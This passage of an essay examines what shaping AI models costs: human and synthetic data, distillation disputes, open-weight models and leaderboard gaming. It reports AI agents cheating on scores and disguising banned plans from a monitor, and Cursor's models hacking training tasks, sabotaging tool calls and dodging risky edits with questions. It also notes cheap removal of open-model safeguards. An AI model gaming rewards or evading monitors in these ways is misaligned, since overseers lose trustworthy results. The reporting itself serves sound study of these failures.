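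The price used for human data is probably too low. It comes from a 2022 project in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers. The conclusions are the same at prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but good human data can cost far more. HelpSteer3, for example, had at least three people judge each pair. At $2.50 per judgement, as in the earlier worked example, a pair would cost at least $7.50, and the dataset priced at $13,000 would cost at least $75,000. A realistic price would make synthetic data look even better.

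### Who paid for the teacher?

The synthetic price leaves out a much larger cost. Banerjee and colleagues used a hosting company's rates for running Qwen3 32B and a model the size of their Tülu teacher. Those rates cover processors, electricity and the host's profit. Anyone can download the models, so the rates presumably include little or nothing to pay the people who shaped them.

Tülu 3 8B began as a pretrained model from Meta and learned mostly from other models' answers. The developers of those models had paid people to do a lot of work writing and comparing answers, so Tülu 3 8B still depended indirectly on data workers.

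Lambert put the cost of the Tülu 3 project at over $1 million. Spreading $1 million over the roughly 215,000 comparisons in the study would raise their price to about $4.67 each, well above the human price of $1.30. A developer that had to pay for the teacher itself would need about 775,000 comparisons before it saved any money. If many users together made 100 million comparisons with the same teacher, its cost would add only one cent to each. The $1 million is a rough guide, because it includes larger models and experiments but excludes Meta's pretraining.

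A developer choosing between the two sources today is right to ignore this cost, since the teacher model already exists and is free to use. The study answers that developer's question well, but it doesn't show that the field could have reached this point without paying people, and it can't show what would happen if everybody stopped paying them.

Copying therefore lets later developers avoid the labour cost of whatever the copied model already does well. They may also copy its mistakes, and they still need people for anything that no available model does well. A developer with the best model in a field cannot copy a better one from someone else, but it can still distil its own larger models into smaller ones, and Lambert says developers often do.

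### Disputes over copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

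The reported numbers have since grown. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a further accusation, made in June, against operators linked to Alibaba. In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. The agencies put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

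This would be tempting because it is much cheaper than paying people. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost $240,000. Paying people $10 per answer would cost $160 million, more than 600 times as much. This is a rough calculation with illustrative prices, and nobody would buy 16 million human answers without first choosing the most useful prompts.

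Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but says the three companies broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions on Claude. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. Anthropic's complaint resembles one that many writers make about pretraining, that a company used their work without permission to build a competing product, though the writers usually had no contract with the developer.

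Terms of service are a fairly weak barrier. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number an ordinary busy customer could easily reach. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A developer can also buy conversations other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that this is harder to stop than direct collection, and the buyer may never have agreed to the model's terms.

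The accusations include much less detail on how much money the copying saved. Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at "a fraction of the cost", but it has an interest in stronger protection and gives no figure. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the US agencies went further and wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations.

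There is also some evidence that copying hasn't replaced paid people at these companies. DeepSeek used annotators for R1, and the largest Chinese developers spend an estimated $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, which they would have little reason to do if they could use Claude's answers instead. They probably copy what existing models do well and pay people for the rest.

Copying another model's answers may not reproduce its safety training. Anthropic says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this claim too, but the mechanism is plausible. A student model learns from the answers it is trained on, so if a developer asks Claude only about programming, the data will contain few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. The developer would then have to do the safety training itself or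 leave it out.

### Automated researchers

AI feedback replaces labellers, and distillation replaces writers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, attempted to replace some of the researchers as well. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 design the training, which led to the fixes mentioned earlier for ten kinds of failure.

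Five agents worked on each failure, such as deception, sycophancy or making things up. Each one read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its score, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used text that the small model had written itself. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

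share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%, so its share is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares on three to five benchmarks. A method had to help on every benchmark to score above 0, because shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

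The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

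An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, excluding processors. A person paid $150 an hour who spends eight hours on one idea costs $1,200. But the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. A researcher who could run 150 experiments might well do better, but would cost far more.

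In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the stronger model's score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3 and the 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2.

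That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is. Llama 2's comparisons also taught the model to be helpful, and the early Opus had already had some safety training. The agent was also optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. Still, the result suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can fix a known fault. In the main experiments, larger training sets did not improve the scores.

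All of this depends on a good measure of the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Choosing or building the benchmarks is substantial work. Each failure needed three to five for the agents to work on and another to keep hidden, or 40 to 60 for ten failures, and the researchers checked each one extensively before using it. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, so people have to repeat this work.

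Somebody also has to monitor the agents. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a banned plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the winning methods came from a cheating attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively could cheat in more serious ways, such as tampering with the scoring.

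If these results hold for larger models and longer tasks, developers will need fewer people to invent fixes and more to define what needs fixing. This would mainly affect researchers and the experts who write tests, since comparing ordinary answers was already the easiest work to automate. People would still do the least predictable work, because when a new model fails in a new way, someone has to notice the failure and find a reliable way to measure it before an agent can improve the score.

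## Which developers can afford it?

People write a rubric or a test once, whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. Shaping is therefore mostly a fixed cost, which a developer with many users can spread across them. A developer with fewer users can still afford shaping if those users pay well, or if it can mostly reuse somebody else's work.

### Cost per user

If F is what a developer spends on shaping and N is its number of users, then

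cost per user = F / N

Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion and has 1.2 billion users, while a small one spends $10 million and has 1 million users. The large developer spends about $0.83 per user and the small one spends $10, about twelve times as much. To match the large developer's cost per user, the small one could spend only about $830,000, which is less than the price of two of the $500,000 vendor contracts that Lambert describes.

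Whether $10 is too much depends on what users pay. If 5% of them pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing, the average user brings in $12 a year. Shaping would then cost the large developer 7% of its revenue and the small developer 83%, leaving the small developer very little for computing. But if the small developer sells only to professionals at $20 a month, it earns $240 a year per user, and $10 is about 4% of that.

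The formula also treats F as a one-time cost, but a developer has to repeat some of the work for each new model because comparisons go out of date and tasks become too easy. If the small developer releases three models in a year and redoes half of the work for each of the second and third, it spends $20 million that year, or $20 per user.

Each language or profession adds a fixed cost of its own, and only some users benefit from it. If C is the cost of covering one profession and s is the share of users who work in it, then

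cost per user who benefits = C / (s × N)

Suppose good training tasks for tax accountants cost $5 million, and one user in 500 is a tax accountant. The large developer has 2.4 million tax accountants among its users and pays about $2 for each, while the small one has 2,000 and pays $2,500 for each. The small developer would do much better to build a product only for tax accountants if it could find a million of them, because it would then pay $5 for each. The same arithmetic applies to a language that few of a developer's users speak.

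Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each including kinds of work that nobody has yet tested a model on. At $5 million per occupation, covering them all would cost over $4 billion, or about $3.33 for each of the large developer's users. The real total could be much lower, because Foody's company sells this work and may benefit from a high count, and because related occupations share many skills. It would still be far more than a developer with $10 million could afford.

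### What each kind of developer buys and borrows

| Developer | What it can buy | What it mostly borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Human comparisons, expert tasks and training environments in many fields at once | Text for pretraining, but little of the shaping |
| Smaller laboratory | A few contracts in fields it chooses | AI feedback and ready-made reward models |
| Academic or open project | Researchers' time and computing | Other models' answers and judgements, and volunteers' work |
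| Company adapting an open model | Tasks and tests for its own product | The model itself |

Google is an example of the first kind. Verdict, citing Reuters, reports that Google had set aside $200 million for human-annotated data in 2025. A developer with that budget can afford to try a vendor that disappoints, since a wasted $500,000 contract would cost it 0.25% of the year's money, compared with 5% of a $10 million budget. According to The Information, Anthropic has tried many data start-ups, and its teams or researchers often make their own deals, while OpenAI has a central team to manage its vendors.

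Many new teams avoid the problem by buying no human comparisons. Lambert says they use AI feedback or reward models that someone else has trained. This is probably the right choice for ordinary chat, where existing models are good judges. But it gives a smaller laboratory little advantage, because its competitors can use the same judges at the same price. Such a laboratory may do better to use its few human-data contracts on a field that larger developers have neglected.

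### Projects that buy no human data

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 show how far a project can get without buying human data. Tülu 3 relied on AI feedback and synthetic data. Many of Olmo 3's comparisons didn't even need a judge, because the developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and treated the large model's answer as better.

Avoiding human comparisons saves considerable money. At Lambert's prices for them, Tülu 3's roughly 300,000 preference pairs would have cost between $300,000 and $3 million, while the whole project cost more than $1 million. But computing is still expensive. Choosing Olmo 3's learning rate and extending its last reinforcement-learning run would together cost about $300,000 in processor time. A university group that can't pay for that can't follow the whole recipe, even though it is available to read.

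Before models could write good training data, open projects asked volunteers to write it. The German non-profit LAION organised the best-known of these projects, OpenAssistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings, an average of about 12 messages and 34 ratings each.

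If each message took five minutes and each rating took 30 seconds, the volunteers worked about 17,300 hours. A vendor that paid its workers $20 an hour, and passed on two-thirds of its price to them, would have charged about $520,000 for this work. That is roughly the size of one small contract for a developer, although this was one of the largest volunteer efforts in the field.

Volunteers are also hard to keep. A developer needs new comparisons each time its model improves, but OpenAssistant closed within a year. Its volunteers had written both the questions and the assistant's answers, so their ratings compared answers written by people rather than by a model in training. Few accountants are likely to spend 12 unpaid hours writing and repairing a single spreadsheet task.

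The volunteers' work did last in another way, because Tülu 3's training set includes about 7,000 examples from OpenAssistant, which were free to reuse. *Alignment-as-a-service*, an older Interconnects essay, had predicted that much of the general-purpose data would become open and reusable, while developers would still need experts.

### How Cursor adapted an open model

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company trained its own model, Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing several abilities, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and considering how efficiently it ran.

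The company first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in an environment that closely copied the one its customers use. It added other rewards and penalties to shape how the model behaved, including a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, according to Moonshot | Composer 2 |
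|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is largest on Cursor's own test, CursorBench, and almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual if Moonshot's figure is right. Cursor has an interest in preferring its own test, but it also has a reasonable argument. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests often are. Outside evidence also suggests that the method works. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the next version, came third on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

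CursorBench also saves labour. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' real work sessions, so the company had already paid for most of the work. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and write the grading criteria, and the company keeps replacing them as models improve. Other companies could do something similar if they keep good records of their employees' work. An insurer, for example, has thousands of settled claims it could use, though it would have to remove customers' personal details first.

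Cursor created many of its later training tasks without having people write them. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and the model learned to cheat on some of them. In one case it worked out what a deleted function had looked like from a file left behind by a code-checking tool. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find and diagnose these tricks, but if engineers then have to repair the tasks, that adds to the labour cost.

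Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a model that anyone can download, but the rest of the project was not cheap. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the computing budget went on Cursor's own training. A company without Cursor's engineers or revenue could download the same model and get much less out of it.

### What money doesn't easily buy

Vendors prefer customers with big budgets and famous names, so Lambert compares getting access to them with getting the latest NVIDIA processors when everybody wants them, since both depend on whom you know. Some vendors have apparently wanted well-known customers so much that they listed companies they had never worked with.

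A developer also has to be able to use the comparisons it buys. Lambert says the training software, the tests and a plan for the data need to be in place before the first batch arrives, and that few organisations have the staff to make full use of human comparisons. Suppose two developers each buy 100,000 comparisons at $5 apiece. If one can use 90% of them before they go out of date and the other only 30%, the first pays $5.56 for each comparison it uses and the second pays $16.67.

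Larger developers are also hiring people to manage this work. Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations* cites an Anthropic job that covers data strategy, vendor relations and the whole process from requirements to production. Sacra expects outside vendors to remain strongest at work that laboratories can't easily do themselves, such as finding scarce experts.

A developer's most valuable advantage may be its users, because they judge the model's work while doing their own. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards. If a programmer keeps the code the model wrote, it was probably good, whereas an annoyed reply suggests it wasn't. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, trains the model on them, and tests and releases the new version. It can repeat this as often as every five hours,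 so the feedback has little time to go out of date.

In a controlled test on Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These are small gains, and a developer needs a lot of users to detect them at all. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two versions gives the number of observations needed for each as

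n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

where p is the usual rate and δ is the change. If users normally keep half of the edits, a 2.28% improvement raises the rate from 50% to 51.14%, so δ is 0.0114 and n is about 31,000. Testing two versions takes about 62,000 edits. A product with a million edits a day would have them in an hour and a half, while a product with a thousand a day would need two months.

Users give this feedback without pay, but engineers still have to work to make it useful. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make a deliberately broken request to one of its tools when it was likely to fail at a task, because the training software discarded those examples instead of punishing them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers had to notice both habits and change the rewards. A more basic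 limit is that users can only reward what they notice, and someone who keeps a piece of code may not find the security hole in it for months.

Large employers can also collect nearly free data from their own staff. In April 2026, Meta began keeping detailed records of its employees' activity at work, which it planned to use to improve its AI systems. But TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that Meta halted the programme in June, after employees' data became visible across the company.

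### When a rival buys the vendor

A vendor also learns from a developer's orders which skills the developer thinks its model lacks, and from the instructions how the developer plans to teach them.

This became a problem in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) reports that the stake is non-voting and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta. Scale was to stay independent, but Google, its largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Fortune (2025) reported that other competitors of Meta had also become wary. OpenAI's finance chief indicated that the company would continue with Scale, but within days a second Fortune (2025) article reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. Kourabi and Patel say that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta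 wouldn't learn which data they wanted most.

Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's 2024 revenue. That was 17% of the total if Scale took in $870 million, as Reuters reported, or about 11% by Kourabi and Patel's figure of $1.4 billion. Either way, Scale lost a lot of business, and Google began talks with Scale's competitors about moving its orders. Large customers seem able to change vendors fairly quickly, perhaps because many vendors recruit from the same pool of workers.

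Meta itself had a similar scare the following year. On 27 March 2026, attackers put a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source software package, online for about 40 minutes. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains that this worried developers more than an ordinary theft of personal data because Mercor had worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the breach might have exposed how several competitors selected data and instructed workers. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company.

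Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a data breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), but it still grew quickly. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. Meta could stop using Mercor because it had other suppliers and owned 49% of one of them.

A small developer would find it much harder to leave a vendor. If its only vendor fails, it has to find another, agree on new instructions and calibrate new workers, which took two months for the *BeaverTails* dataset. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that one vendor, Sama, whose Kenyan staff labelled disturbing text for OpenAI, is winding down and selling its assets.

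### Is human data a lasting barrier?

One view is that human data protects the leading laboratories from competition. They can pay experts in every profession, they get the vendors' attention first, and their users improve their models every day. Some of the benefit may not show up in test scores. In an April 2026 essay that Buteau quotes, Lambert wrote that closed models have "certain hard-to-measure qualities" that benchmarks don't capture well. If that is right, an open model with the same scores may still be noticeably worse to work with.

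Others argue that copying and open models gradually remove the cost barrier. Developers can train on a leading model's answers and release the result for anyone to download. Foody argues that a company can now adapt a capable open model with a fraction of a leading laboratory's resources. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company, Mercor, hopes to sell data to such companies, but Cursor's experience supports it.

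Both views could be partly right, because copying takes time. Suppose a developer spends $500 million teaching its model new skills, and open models match them six months later. A developer with 1.2 billion users must earn an extra 7 cents a month from each to recover the money in that time, while one with 10 million users must earn $8.33. If open models catch up in three months, the smaller developer needs $16.67 a month from each user. Copying therefore seems most dangerous for mid-sized laboratories, which have to pay for original data but have too few users to recover the cost in time. The largest can manage with a short lead, and companies that adapt open models benefit from a shorter one.

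An open model gave Cursor a competitive product, but the company evidently didn't think that adapting other people's models would be enough in the long run. While Composer 2.5 was still using the Kimi model, Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computing in total. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) lists access to SpaceX's computing as a main benefit of the purchase, and says it will allow stronger models that are cheaper to run.

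### American companies and Chinese open models

The best recent evidence on adoption is a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on 20 November. The committees say that American businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

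Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. Anysphere's case is different. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot says that Anysphere's Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

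This is strong evidence that companies can now get useful models without paying for most of the shaping, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is. The committees call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and $5,000 is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size. Sales figures don't help much either, because they leave out free downloads. The committees' Republican chairs also want the government to support American alternatives, which gives them a reason to emphasise how far the Chinese models have spread.

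Adoption shows only that three companies found the models good enough for certain jobs at a very low price, not that the models are reliable. If 1% of Airbnb's summaries contained a serious mistake, that would be 2,500 a day, but the company might still reasonably keep the model if its staff caught most of them. The same error rate could be unacceptable in a hospital. The companies also customised some of the models and chose where to use them, so their results are weak evidence of what another business would get from the original download.

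A company also cannot assume that a model's safety training comes with it. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model made by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. That risk applies to open-weight models from any country. Someone who has the weights can undo refusal training on which the developer may have spent millions of dollars, and doing so costs less than many individual training tasks for experts.

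Free models will also keep coming only if somebody keeps paying for them. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and that state investment and subsidised computing help support them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company could keep using the version it has already downloaded, but to get a better one it might have to pay the developer, switch to another model or do more of the shaping itself. DoorDash estimates that replacing one of its Chinese models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

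## How do buyers, evaluators and regulators judge work they cannot see?

A company choosing a model can see the price and perhaps the model's size, but not how carefully the developer shaped it, and this affects how much shaping developers do. A developer that wants to make money will keep spending on shaping until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of its own losses, such as departing customers, refunds and lawsuits. Harm to other people affects that decision only if it causes the developer such losses.

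### Where the spending stops

Suppose a model sometimes gives subtly wrong tax advice, causing $20 million of harm a year. Each $1 million spent on shaping halves the remaining harm. The developer bears 30% of the harm, because some customers notice the mistakes and leave.

| Shaping | Harm it prevents | Developer's gain at 30% | Developer's gain at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $10 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
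| Second | $5 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Third | $2.5 million | $0.75 million | $0.38 million |
| Fourth | $1.25 million | $0.38 million | $0.19 million |
| Fifth | $0.63 million | $0.19 million | $0.09 million |

The first four purchases are worth making if everyone's losses are counted. The developer stops after two, leaving $5 million of harm a year. Another $2 million of work would prevent $3.75 million of that harm. If fewer customers can trace the bad advice to the model, the developer's share of the losses might fall to 15%. It would then stop after the first purchase, leaving $10 million of harm a year.

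By this rule, developers should fix the most visible faults first. A needless refusal annoys the customer immediately, while a security hole in code the model writes can stay hidden much longer, and then mostly hurts the customer's own users. Some developers also care about harm they don't bear themselves, which has the same effect as bearing a larger share of it.

### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know whether their cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

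The same could happen with models. Suppose a carefully shaped model is worth $100 a month to a business and costs $70 to supply, while a careless one is worth $60 and costs $40. If half the models are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $80. The careful developer then makes $10 a month per customer and the careless one makes $40, so developers have a reason to skip the work. Once fewer than a quarter of the models are careful, buyers will pay less than $70, and the careful developers lose money and leave the market. Buyers would have paid them $100 if they could have recognised the better model.

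Buyers have some protection against bad models, because they can try a model for a month and developers have reputations to protect. But a trial mainly reveals common faults. If a model fails badly once in 1,000 requests, a buyer who tests it on 100 has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

There is some evidence that buyers with more at stake get more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The four that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances because they take on some of the model's risks. However, the sample of four is small, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the average for all 13.

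### What buyers look at instead

| Signal | What it measures | Rough cost | How a developer can tune to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Which of two answers volunteers prefer | Votes are free, but 2 million would cost $2 million at $1 each | Test many versions and release the one that scores best |
| Model judge | Which of two answers another model prefers | About $5 for 500 comparisons at one cent each | Train on the kind of answer the judge likes |
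| Benchmark | How many set tasks the model gets right | $100,000 to $1 million to write 500 expert tasks, at the prices given earlier | Train on similar tasks |
| Developer's safety report | Results of tests the developer chose | Time of staff and outside testers | Choose what to test and when to publish |

### Votes on a public leaderboard

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, whose operators go by the name LMArena. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same method that developers use to train reward models. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by D points should win with probability

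1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4.

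Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, because the highest score is usually partly luck. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

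LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. The scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. The study's simulated benefit from private testing depended on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model. This gain shrinks as new votes come in.

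LMArena seems to be right that luck matters less as votes accumulate. But voters may also like some versions of a model more than others, and more votes won't remove that advantage. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger Cohere model is more than chance would usually produce. LMArena considers it a good thing that testing helps developers find their best model, which is true for a buyer who wants what the voters want.

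404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a leaderboard in April 2025, which confused users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. According to Surge AI, this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 leaderboard votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though even careful raters often disagree. Surge AI sells the work of paid raters, so it benefits if people distrust unpaid ones.

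The two sides also argue about access. LMArena says any developer can test as many versions as the platform can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Willison complained that LMArena's first response ignored the main problem, that developers could hide their bad scores. LMArena has since said that if a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time and to publish every score.

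### Votes as free training data

A developer that hosts its own model for the leaderboard sees every prompt users send to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while models from the start-up Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

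LMArena also objects that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and says the correct figure is 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the study's 8.9% counts only models with fully open licences. Adding open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%.

The data is useful for training because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Volunteers who think they are only grading models are also supplying training data, and the largest developers get the most of it.

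### Model judges

To measure the effect of training on this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter base model, changing only how much of the training data came from the leaderboard. They tested each model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult leaderboard prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

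| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled without any gain in general knowledge. LMArena fairly objects that this experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with a model as judge, so it doesn't show that a developer could gain as much from human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's, but such a correlation can break down once developers train for the test.

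The experiment is better evidence about model judges. A developer that uses a judge's verdicts as a training reward risks over-optimisation, as with a reward model. A buyer who uses the same judge will then see an excellent score, inflated by any habits that the judge overrates.

### Which benchmark questions should count most?

Most benchmarks report a simple average, so every question counts equally. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask how much each question should count if developers work to raise their scores. They adapt a principal-agent model, which economists use to study how one party can get another to do what it wants by paying for measured results. In their version, the benchmark's designer chooses a weight for each question, and a developer then decides where to direct its effort.

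With a single question, the best weight is

v = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is how much society values improvement on the question, x is how much improvement a given amount of effort buys, s is how much the result varies by chance, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. Suppose two questions, each considered alone, are equally valuable, with w = 1 and r = 1. If the first is easy to improve and reliable (x = 4, s = 1), its weight should be 0.8. If the second is hard to improve and noisy (x = 1, s = 4), its weight should be 0.2, because a large weight would mostly expose the developer to bad luck.

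In this model, the developer's effort on each quality is proportional to that quality's weight in the score. A quality that no question measures has no weight, so it improves only if work on something else happens to help. This is the same as the tax-advice problem, except that the score replaces the developer's profit.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated costs for OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks, using a family of 4-billion-parameter models that had received different amounts of each kind of training. The costs below are for raising the score by one full unit, notionally the difference between always answering a question wrong and always answering it right.

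| Cheapest way to improve the answer | Share of questions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| More pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

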